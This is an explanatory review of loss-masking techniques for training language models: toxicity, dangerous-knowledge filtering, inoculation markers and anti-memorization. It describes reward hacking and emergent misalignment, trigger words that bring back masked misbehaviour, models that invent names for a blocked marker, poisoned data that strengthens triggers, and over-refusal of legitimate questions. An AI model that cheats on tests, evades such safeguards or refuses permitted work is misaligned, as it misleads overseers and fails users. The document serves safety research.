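| Claims the base model finds unlikely removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Unknown claims removed, refusals added where too little remained | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The third method is the closest to a mask because it leaves out doubtful claims without adding refusals. It improved accuracy with almost no loss of supported claims, but the model still answered nearly every question. With the fourth method, the model often refused, and its refusal rate on questions about invented things rose from 51% to 79%. But 37% of its refusals on that test were to questions with real answers, and it refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing.

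Refusal examples weren't enough by themselves either. In the first experiment, they had little effect alongside answers full of unknown claims. Masking could complement them by removing those claims from the loss, but the claims would remain in the context. None of these papers compares masking unknown facts with deleting them.

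## Letting a model read toxic text without learning to write it

Developers usually filter insults, threats and slurs out of pretraining data so that the model won't learn to write them. But this leaves the model with little exposure to such text when it has to moderate a forum or respond to an abusive user. Ordinary training on toxic text makes a model better at recognizing it but also more likely to produce it. Later training can suppress toxic output, though attackers have repeatedly found ways around this.

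Masking can separate the ability to read toxic text from the ability to write it, because a masked insult is no longer a training target but still serves as context. Yuan and colleagues found that masked errors still did harm as context. With toxic text, however, the developer wants the masked tokens to keep influencing the model.

### The SLUNG experiment

Wang and colleagues call their method SLUNG, for "selective loss to understand but not generate". It labels each token as high-risk (r = 1) or low-risk (r = 0) and minimizes

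L = −Σ [ (1 − rᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + rᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

In the masked version, f is zero. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p), which penalizes the token.

The researchers started from a nearly finished copy of OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Its developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. The researchers repeated the last 1,020 steps of pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, but replaced some documents with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. These made up about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total. A classifier scored each sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers sorted the sentences into three bands by score. The table shows how each model treated each band.

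| Model | Harmless (below 0.0001), 97M tokens | Possibly toxic, 81M tokens | Definitely toxic (above 0.99), 34M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless Reddit only | Trained | Absent | Absent |
| All Reddit | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| SLUNG, masked | Trained | Masked | Masked |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | Trained | Trained | Penalized |

Nearly half of the tokens in these "toxic" documents were in harmless sentences, and SLUNG depends on them. The masked model would learn nothing from a document made up entirely of toxic sentences. Suppose one commenter insults another's cooking and someone replies, "There was no need for that." Understanding the insult helps the model predict the reply, so training on the reply also trains the model to understand the insult.

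Wang and colleagues measured how much toxic text the models wrote by having them continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and scoring the results with an automatic tool. They measured how well the models recognized toxic text by training a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. They trained each model three times, with different selections of Reddit text.

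The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxicity. The model trained on all of the Reddit text wrote clearly more toxic text than any other. Both versions of SLUNG recognized toxicity better than all three baselines and wrote much less toxic text than the all-Reddit model. After further training on 150,000 instruction examples, every model recognized toxicity better, and no baseline beat either version of SLUNG on both measures.

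The masked model and the one trained on harmless Reddit sentences were both trained to predict the same kinds of sentences. They differed mainly in that the masked model also had toxic sentences in its context. Training on harmless sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the improvement must have come largely from having toxic text as context.

It is harder to explain why SLUNG also beat the all-Reddit model at recognition, since that model read the same text and trained on more of it. Perhaps predicting the next toxic word competes with storing information about the sentence. Monea and colleagues looked for this kind of conflict in ordinary text and found only a small effect. The probe shows only that the information is present in the model. Wang and colleagues didn't ask their models to moderate comments, so it is unclear how well the models would use it.

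In a smaller experiment, with one run per setting and a billion training tokens, the researchers varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition in both the masked model and the all-Reddit model. Both also wrote more toxic text, though the increase was much smaller with the mask. Masking therefore reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, possibly because the classifier missed a hostile tone in some of the unmasked sentences. The unlikelihood version did well with small amounts of toxic text, but the masked version made better use of large amounts.

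### What the penalty costs on harmless text

Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity on new text from the original pretraining mix and on new, harmless Reddit text.

| Model | Original mix | Harmless Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | – | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit only | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| All Reddit | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| SLUNG, masked | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 10.83 | 17.91 |

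The methods did not differ noticeably on the original mix. On Reddit text, the masked model improved on the original OLMo by 1.64 and the unlikelihood model by only 0.87. The unlikelihood penalty probably fell mostly on ordinary words in abusive comments, which would have made the model worse at predicting casual forum language. A developer who wants a model to talk normally in places where people are often rude would do better with the mask.

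### Learning about authors without naming them

A second test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Wang and colleagues designed the test as a simplified version of a copyright problem, in which a model should know about a work without reproducing it. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on only the answers and treated the authors' names as high-risk tokens. One answer lists three of Jaime Vasquez's best-selling true crime books. The masked model isn't trained to write "Jaime Vasquez", but it reads the name before predicting the titles.

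The researchers then asked the questions, which usually contain the author's name. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gave all of the correct information, or at least some correct information that wasn't already in the question.

| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
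| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Models trained with either version of SLUNG learned most of what ordinary fine-tuning taught and rarely used a name. The original OLMo had no information about the authors and copied names from the questions. The masked model could also have copied names without being penalized, but it avoided them almost as consistently as the model trained with a penalty. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it answered that "she" is best known for writing Chick Lit. In other answers it left out the subject or began with "Critics have praised his meticulous research".

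This avoidance is an extreme case of how masks based on scores can tilt a model toward the words that stay in the loss. Suppose 70% of the answers begin with a name, 10% with a pronoun and 20% with something else. If every name is masked, the loss is lowest when the model begins with a pronoun a third of the time and never with a name. A mask therefore indirectly penalizes the masked word wherever other words can take its place. Where no other word ever appears, as with a surname after a first name, no alternative in the loss pushes the masked word's probability down.

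Avoiding names may also explain some of the loss in accuracy. In the training answers, facts often come soon after the author's name. A model that repeats the name recreates that context, while one that writes "she" has to find the name further back, in the question. The mask also gives the model no direct practice in going from a fact to a name, so it would probably do badly if asked who wrote a particular book.

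The same habit could be a problem in moderation. If a moderator asks which words in a comment broke the rules, a model trained with a mask on toxic text might describe the offending phrase without quoting it. The toxicity experiment didn't test this.

### Choosing the toxic tokens

SLUNG inherits the mistakes of its classifier, which judges one sentence at a time. A threat that is clear only from an earlier message could get a low toxicity score and stay in the loss, while a harmless sentence that quotes a slur could be left out of it entirely. Wang and colleagues used the same classifier that filtered OLMo's original data, and say developers could substitute a better one.

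Another option is to choose tokens by their estimated effect on the model. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how training on a piece of data changes a particular behavior. Standard influence functions failed to find the harmful training records, so *IF-GUIDE* adapts them to score individual tokens by how much they contribute to toxicity, then suppresses the effect of high-scoring tokens during training. A model with 7.5 times fewer parameters could replace a billion-parameter one for computing the scores, which reduces the computation needed.

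Choosing which tokens to mask by their estimated influence can change a model's behavior even when the tokens have no relevant meaning. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned a billion-parameter Llama model to continue lists with random numbers. They estimated how training on each number would affect the model's likelihood of naming the elephant as its favorite animal, then masked the 27% of numbers that they estimated would reduce it most. The model chose elephants 80% of the time, up from 17%, averaged over five runs. Masking the same share at random had almost no effect.

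These results are preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works. The most effective numbers differed between models and even between runs of the same training recipe. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to pick out such a precise set of tokens by accident. Still, the experiment is a reason to test a masked model for changes with no obvious connection to the masked text.

SLUNG also needs testing at a larger scale. The models trained with it had only a billion parameters, and the toxicity experiment covered just the end of pretraining. Wang and colleagues hope that using SLUNG from the start of pretraining would make models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). Testing that would require control over all of the pretraining data, because any unmasked toxic text could teach the model to write more of it.

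### Masking a marker instead of the bad text

Sometimes a developer can't mask the bad text because it also contains something the model should learn. For example, coding examples might teach useful skills along with a habit of cheating on tests. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, which *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes as bad behavior spreading from a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, to unrelated situations.

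Inoculation prompting is a simple way to limit the spread of bad behavior learned in training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) change the training prompts to request the bad behavior, such as hard-coding a solution to pass the tests, and leave that instruction out when they use the model. The model has learned to cheat when told to, which makes it less likely to cheat without the instruction.

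O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, replace the instruction with a new token that has no prior meaning. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and they use it to give the token a meaning:

1. They train a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of earlier pretraining data. The documents show AI systems behaving badly in a special mode named by the marker, and explain that the same systems behave well outside it.
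2. They mask the loss wherever the marker is the target. The rest of each document counts, including the bad behavior.
3. They teach the model to chat, using 200,000 conversations that never mention the marker.
4. They fine-tune it on about 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous financial, medical or sports advice. The system message says that the model is in the special mode.
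5. They test the model without the marker.

This is nearly the reverse of SLUNG, because the model learns to write the harmful text but is never trained to write the marker that labels it. If the marker is a new token, it is also easy to block during generation, so the model can't write it and switch itself into the special mode.

The special midtraining reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on new questions like those used in fine-tuning, and from an average of 41% to 17% across six broader tests. The model still picked up harmless features of the same data. When the bad advice was in German or Shakespearean English, for example, it kept writing that way without the marker. But inoculation prompting, which used no midtraining, reduced misalignment further on the first kind of question and about as much on the broader tests.

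### Why masking the marker helps

O'Brien and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the same data and settings but without masking the marker. In tests without the marker, the masked model was much safer. It was also slightly more capable, and both models learned the harmless styles about equally well. The researchers call masking an important design choice but say that the mechanism "remains poorly understood".

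In fine-tuning, the marker appeared only in system messages, which were excluded from the loss for both models. The mask therefore changed the loss only in midtraining. Yet both models behaved equally well until they were fine-tuned on dangerous advice, so the mask must have changed how they learned from that advice.

The unmasked model may have learned the connection between the marker and bad behavior in both directions. By predicting the marker in documents about bad behavior, it would have learned to predict the special mode whenever such behavior seemed likely. A risky question could then produce some of the same internal activity as the marker itself. The masked model was directly trained only to go from the marker to the behavior. Nobody has tested this explanation.

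The models could still refer to the mode without writing the marker, much as the model that wrote "she" for Roshni Rahman referred to her without using her name. O'Brien and colleagues also trained some models by RL to give dangerous advice, with the marker blocked during generation. The models often said the advice came from a special mode with an invented name, such as "elcome mode", and the researchers had to withhold the reward for such answers. Some later described their own state as "quarantined", even though the instructions for writing the midtraining documents had banned the ordinary word "quarantine".

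### Getting past the marker

The bad behavior remains in the model, and restoring the marker brings misalignment back to roughly the level of a model without the special midtraining. Similar words can also bring it back. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers when the system message named an ordinary-sounding mode.

| System message | Questions like those in fine-tuning | Broader tests |
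|---|---|---|
| No mode named | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the rates were 2% or less with all four messages. In the RL experiments, telling a model that it was not in the special mode didn't reliably help either. This suggests that the models responded more to the marker's presence than to the meaning of the surrounding sentence.

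The method is also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the synthetic documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made misalignment more common, perhaps because the model learned more from the examples of bad behavior than from the statements limiting that behavior to one mode. The settings tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model didn't work consistently at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion. Documents in which the special mode only made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from tying the bad behavior to any distinctive prompt, whatever the prompt means.

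Wang and colleagues object to control tokens in general because the model still learns to produce the risky text, and anyone with access to the weights can manipulate the token. A hosted service has more control over the token. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a marker to restrict dangerous knowledge, and the server places that marker at the start of the model's reply, where a user can't insert it. This doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

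Adding good examples can make this problem worse. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating that all carried an inoculation prompt. With that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to its rate before fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 16%. The rate with a normal prompt didn't change.

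Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first model's training data couldn't show whether the cheating went with the task or with the prompt, because the task and prompt always appeared together. The clean examples showed the same kind of task without cheating, which left the prompt as the explanation. If markers work the same way, training on a lot of good, unmarked data would help confine bad behavior to the marker but also make the marker a stronger trigger. A safety test that never includes the marker would detect only the improvement.

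## Masking dangerous knowledge during pretraining

Masking toxic text works because a model still learns from words it isn't trained to write. For the same reason, a developer who wants to keep a model from learning about a subject, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, can't fully do so by masking text about it.

Developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out during pretraining because it is hard to remove later. Attackers find ways around refusals, and methods for erasing knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, often fail after a little retraining. The standard approach is to delete whole documents from the training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered text. It kept documents with fewer than two blocked terms, about 90% of the total, and used a classifier to review the rest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data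 Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing.

Deleting documents also deletes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that EleutherAI's classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with this classifier removed more than 8% of the training data.

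In January 2026, two researchers reported experiments in which they labeled individual tokens and compared two ways of treating those tokens with deleting whole documents.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Small models have too little dangerous capability to measure, so the researchers chose medicine as the forget domain, the knowledge a model should lack. All other knowledge was the retain domain, which the model should keep. Biology was the hardest part to keep because it is so closely related to medicine. The researchers classified symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics.

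They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. Suppose one page contains the sentence "Last week, botulism from home-canned beans closed the restaurant", and the classifier marks only "botulism" as medical.

| Treatment | What the model reads | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Document filtering | Nothing if the classifier flags the page, otherwise the whole sentence | Nothing, or every word |
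| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "botulism" |
| Removal | The sentence with a placeholder for "botulism" | Every word except "botulism" |

### Labeling the tokens

The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The researchers produced the labels in four steps.

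1. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above their mean).
3. The label then spread to neighboring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, until no more tokens qualified. This lets it cover a span such as "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
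4. Running the 9-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens.

A classifier needs the text both before and after a token. "Virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, and the next few words often show which. The researchers therefore trained one small language model to read forward and another to read backward, then fitted a linear probe to their combined internal states. On web text, the final version reached an F1 score of 0.894, where 1 would mean no missed tokens and no false alarms. ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model, reached 0.812.

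According to the token labels, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of all documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of harmless text while leaving medical passages in pages about other subjects.

### How much medicine the models learned

The researchers measured ignorance as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C reaches some loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with only C′, then

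slowdown = C / C′

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Token-level filtering beat document filtering at every model size, and both became more effective as models grew. In a separate test at 521 million parameters, the researchers varied how much text each classifier filtered. At the same loss on medical text, the token-level models had a lower loss on biology.

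However, loss on medical text makes masking look more effective than it is. A masked model was not trained to produce medical words, so it gives them a low probability whether or not it has learned what they mean. The masked model that wrote "she" in place of an author's name had still learned much of what the author had written. Because of this problem, the researchers also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models with questions.

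After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from many fields, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-level models scored lower than the document-filtered one on the American exam and on the medical part of MMLU. Their scores dropped slightly in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged how well chat versions of the models answered common health questions. According to the paper's main text, token-level filtering made the answers four times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. A caption gives these drops as three times and up to 20 times, respectively. Document filtering had a smaller effect. All the models performed about equally well on everyday requests.

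The difference is clear in the published answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave an answer about food poisoning and undercooked meat. The masked model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with removal described a kind of cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the masked model gave an answer comparing their temperatures in degrees Celsius.

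### Why masking trails removal

Masking and removal differed most clearly when the researchers imitated an attacker who has a model's weights and wants to recover the knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU, a leading unlearning method, to the unfiltered model. RMU pushes a finished model's internal states on forget-domain text toward a random direction. The table shows how much text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed, as a multiple of what the RMU model needed.

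| Treatment | Retraining text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Removal | 13 |

Masking held out twice as long as document filtering, but removal held out more than four times as long as masking. Masking and removal leave the same tokens out of the loss, so the difference must come from the model's input. In the sentence about the restaurant, the masked model learns to use "botulism" to predict "home-canned beans" and begins to connect the word with food. With removal, the same prediction can only teach the model that a placeholder sometimes precedes canned beans.

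This partial learning wasn't enough for the masked model to answer the question about botulism. It may still have made the attacker's job easier, since a model that already has useful representations of medical words has less to learn. Masking does keep the text coherent, which should help the model learn everything else, although the exam scores show no such benefit. A placeholder could still do more harm in a field whose terms appear in almost every sentence.

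In tests with models of up to 521 million parameters, masking that began 40% of the way through pretraining was about a tenth as effective as masking from the start. A developer who saves effort by filtering only the later, more carefully chosen data would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A model that knows no medicine may still answer medical questions, as the advice about botulism shows, even though a developer would want it to refuse. Refusing could be harder for a model that has seen little of the subject, because it has to recognize which questions to refuse. Training on filtered data, for example, made OLMo worse at recognizing toxic text.

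The researchers trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests, then tested them on new examples of both. They repeated the training three times.

| Treatment | New health questions | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Refused twice as often as the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model | Answered |
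| Document filtering | Refused | Refused almost as often as health questions |

When the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, removal again did best, and masking matched the unfiltered model.

They attribute this to the models learning to tell trained tokens from untrained ones. Toxic comments can use ordinary words, so a model has to understand a comment to recognize it as toxic. A medical question, by contrast, contains words the model has barely trained on, and the model can refuse whenever they appear. This would also explain the weaker result with masking, because a model trained with masking has at least seen those words many times.

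If the explanation is right, such a model should have trouble telling unfamiliar subjects apart. The researchers tested this with linear probes on 61-million-parameter models. Probes on the token-filtered models separated medical papers from other text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. So a developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble getting it to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering ones about neurology.

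### When the labels are wrong

Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, the researchers flipped a random share r of its labels. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

When labels are 89% accurate, flipping one in ten raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first few extra errors and then leveled off. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the last few points of accuracy, which are the hardest to achieve.

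A developer can compensate for the tokens a classifier misses by masking more than necessary. Suppose that 20 of every 100 tokens are medical. A balanced classifier might catch 90% of them and wrongly mask 5% of the rest, leaving 2 medical tokens and 76 others in the loss. A more aggressive setting might catch 99% and wrongly mask half of the rest, leaving 0.2 medical tokens and 40 others. The model then trains on a tenth as many medical tokens and about half as many others. Large models can learn a subject well from less text, so masking the extra tokens harms them less.

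In the experiments, larger models came closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine when masking was more aggressive, but every model did worse on non-medical text than it would have with milder masking. A developer has to make up for this loss by training a larger model than the retained knowledge would otherwise need.

Coarse labels did less damage than random errors. When Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or documents and every token inherited that label, a classifier trained on those labels was only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. A 224-million-parameter token classifier trained on labels from a 13-million-parameter one was more accurate than its teacher. In the same experiment with document classifiers, the student was consistently worse than its teacher.

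This matters because the researchers used labelers far more capable than the models they were training. The developer of a leading model has no such labeler and would have to rely on a weaker one.

### Confining the knowledge and then deleting it

Shilov and colleagues handle label errors differently. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains the model on the dangerous text but confines what it learns from that text to a small set of weights, which they delete afterward. SGTM builds on gradient routing, an earlier method that uses labels on the training data to control which parts of a network the data can change.

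Before training, the developer sets aside a few attention heads and hidden units in every layer for the forget domain. Their weights are called θ_forget, and all the other weights are called θ_retain. The developer also sorts the training examples into three groups, which the software treats differently.

| Example | While the model reads it | While gradients flow back | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
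| Labeled as forget | All weights are active | The software sets the gradients of θ_retain to zero | θ_forget |
| Labeled as retain | The software sets θ_forget to zero | Nothing special happens | θ_retain |
| Unlabeled | All weights are active | Nothing special happens | Both |

After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. The treatment of retain examples prepares the model for this step by training it to work without those weights.

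Unlike a loss mask, which selects the tokens that produce corrections, SGTM selects the weights that receive them. Masked medical terms leaked into the model because later, harmless words still produced corrections that reached them. In a labeled article, SGTM confines those corrections to the selected weights too. But these experiments applied SGTM to whole examples, so a dangerous sentence in an unlabeled article is treated like the rest of the article.

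#### Hiding Spanish stories among English ones

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters and set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled.

With 1% unlabeled, SGTM made the model almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. Its English suffered slightly, ending about where a model trained on filtered data stood after 80% of its training. With 20% unlabeled, the model read 144 million tokens of Spanish that the software didn't confine. After the deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage:

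leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every story that the filter misses. SGTM kept leakage between 0.5% and 2% in the 64-million-parameter model with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled, though leakage was higher in smaller models.

Leakage is probably low because the labeled stories turn the reserved weights into the part of the model that handles Spanish. The model then uses those weights to predict unlabeled Spanish stories too, so they receive most of the correction. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients without any masking. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. The remaining weights received slightly larger updates from English, but the difference was too small to fully explain the low leakage.

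The leakage figures may be somewhat too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign far too low a probability to words it could still use. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by training one adjustment per vocabulary item before measuring the loss, but they skipped this step when measuring leakage.

#### Biology on Wikipedia

The second test used real labeling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label, so a lot of biology remained in articles about other subjects.

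They compared SGTM with two document filters. The weak filter deleted only biology articles, and the strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A high number is good for biology, since that is the knowledge they wanted to remove, but bad for every other subject.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
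|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A figure of 95% corresponds to a slowdown by a factor of 20, and 99% to a factor of about 100. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of neighboring subjects. On general subjects, it needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training (the paper also gives the figure as 6%). The filters did better there because the compute saved by deleting articles went into extra training on the remaining ones. Repeating the experiment with military history as the forget domain gave similar results.

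The advantage was smaller in the test of resistance to retraining. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it was as good at biology as the unfiltered model.

| Treatment | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to recover its biology knowledge, but no longer than the strictly filtered model. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general subjects. The SGTM model recovered biology faster at first and then at about the same pace, so some of the knowledge had been easy to restore.

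The document filters lasted about seven times as long as RMU here, but only 1.5 times as long in the medicine experiments. RMU's performance depends on the model and on its settings, so these multiples can't be compared across papers. None of these experiments tests SGTM directly against token removal, which would be the most useful comparison for a developer choosing between them.

#### Larger models and separate modules

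Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject, and switched off a subject's modules to remove that subject. Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's modules. It sometimes updates the shared weights too, which helps the model learn the subject but makes the subject harder to remove.

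One 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When every document was labeled, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The two methods also performed similarly across models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

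When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training data, modules worked better than filtering. The model predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training with filtering, and after 60% with modules. It was still far from ignorant of these subjects, since even modules slowed its learning of them by less than a factor of two. The slowdown may be this small partly because much of the loss on a technical paper comes from ordinary English, which any model of this size learns from the rest of its data.

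More recent work applies gradient routing after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains add-on weights for frozen models of up to 8 billion parameters in RL and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It targets bad behavior that a flawed monitor sometimes misses. These label errors are harder to handle than random ones because the monitor always misses the same things.

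### Knowledge that filtering doesn't reach

These methods control what a model learns in training, but a user can still supply dangerous knowledge in the prompt. EleutherAI's filtered models were vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable too. A capable model may need only a few pages of a textbook, which an agent with a search engine can find. The researchers who ran the medicine experiments therefore recommend combining filtering with refusals and monitoring. They point out that a model without background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous request, which gives a monitor more chances to catch it, but only if the model writes out its reasoning.

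A second gap comes from labeling tokens by subject. The classifier finds tokens that are about medicine, but a developer wants to find the tokens that make a model better at it. A chapter on statistics or laboratory technique might improve a model's medical research without containing any medical terms. In an extreme example, Long and Paulo's experiment, masking certain random numbers made a model favor elephants, even though the numbers' meaning had nothing to do with elephants. Influence estimates could in principle find such tokens, but computing them for an entire pretraining corpus would take a lot of compute. Very large models might also learn a dangerous skill from the few relevant passages that any classifier misses. The medicine experiments showed no sign of this, but they stopped at 1.8 billion parameters.

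Dual-use subjects pose a different problem, because knowledge that helps one person develop a vaccine may help another build a weapon. A developer could give the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one, perhaps made by training the filtered model further on the missing text. This should take the developer much less compute than a second pretraining run, since filtering has most of its effect early on, but an attacker would still need a lot of compute to do the same.

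A single SGTM run could in principle supply both versions, the complete one before the deletion and the public one after it. With the settings used in the main Wikipedia test, however, the complete version was poor at biology because so few weights could learn from biology articles. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. This figure fell to 30% when Shilov and colleagues reserved more weights for biology and let biology text update some of the shared ones. After the deletion, an ordinary model could have matched the public version on biology with 88% less compute, so the public version kept more biology than it would have with either document filter.

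Roland and colleagues' modules offer finer control, because a developer can switch on any combination of subjects for a particular customer. In their tests, performance on virology stayed the same when the other modules were also on, even though the model had never trained with all of them active. They haven't tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning or RL. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when both rely on largely the same knowledge.

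## Masking private text to prevent memorization

Language models memorize some of their training text and can repeat it word for word, so a model trained on a customer's phone number might reproduce it. A developer who wants to prevent this has a narrower goal than one who wants a model to know no virology. The model may learn what phone numbers look like and what people use them for, as long as it can't reproduce this one. Masking suits the narrower goal better because it removes the training that directly teaches a model to write the masked tokens.

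### Dropping a fixed share of tokens

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen et al., 2024) proposed a mask that doesn't require the developer to know which passages are sensitive. Goldfish loss masks about one in every k tokens throughout the training data, where k is usually three or four. To recite a passage, a model has to get every token right. It may have memorized the tokens that counted toward the loss, but it has to guess the masked ones, and a wrong guess makes its output diverge from the original.

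Small chances of error add up over a long passage. Suppose the model predicts memorized tokens with a probability of 99.9% and masked ones with a probability of 95%. If one token in three is masked, the chance of reproducing n tokens perfectly is

0.999^(2n/3) · 0.95^(n/3)

Goldfish loss protects a page of ordinary prose much better than a sentence. It reduces the probability that the model reproduces a 256-token passage verbatim from 77.4% to 1.06%. For a 16-token passage, the probability falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%.

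Repeated text needs special care because models are more likely to memorize it. Suppose 50 websites carry the same news article, and the software masks a random quarter of the tokens in each copy. Each token then counts toward the loss in about 37 of the 50 copies, so the model can learn the whole article. Masking every fourth position in each training sequence also fails, because the article starts at a different position in each one.

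Goldfish loss instead chooses which tokens to mask with a hash, a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. For each token, the software hashes the h tokens before it to a number between 0 and 1, and masks the token if the number is below 1/k. Every copy of a passage therefore gets the same mask, except in the first h tokens, where the hash depends on text before the passage.

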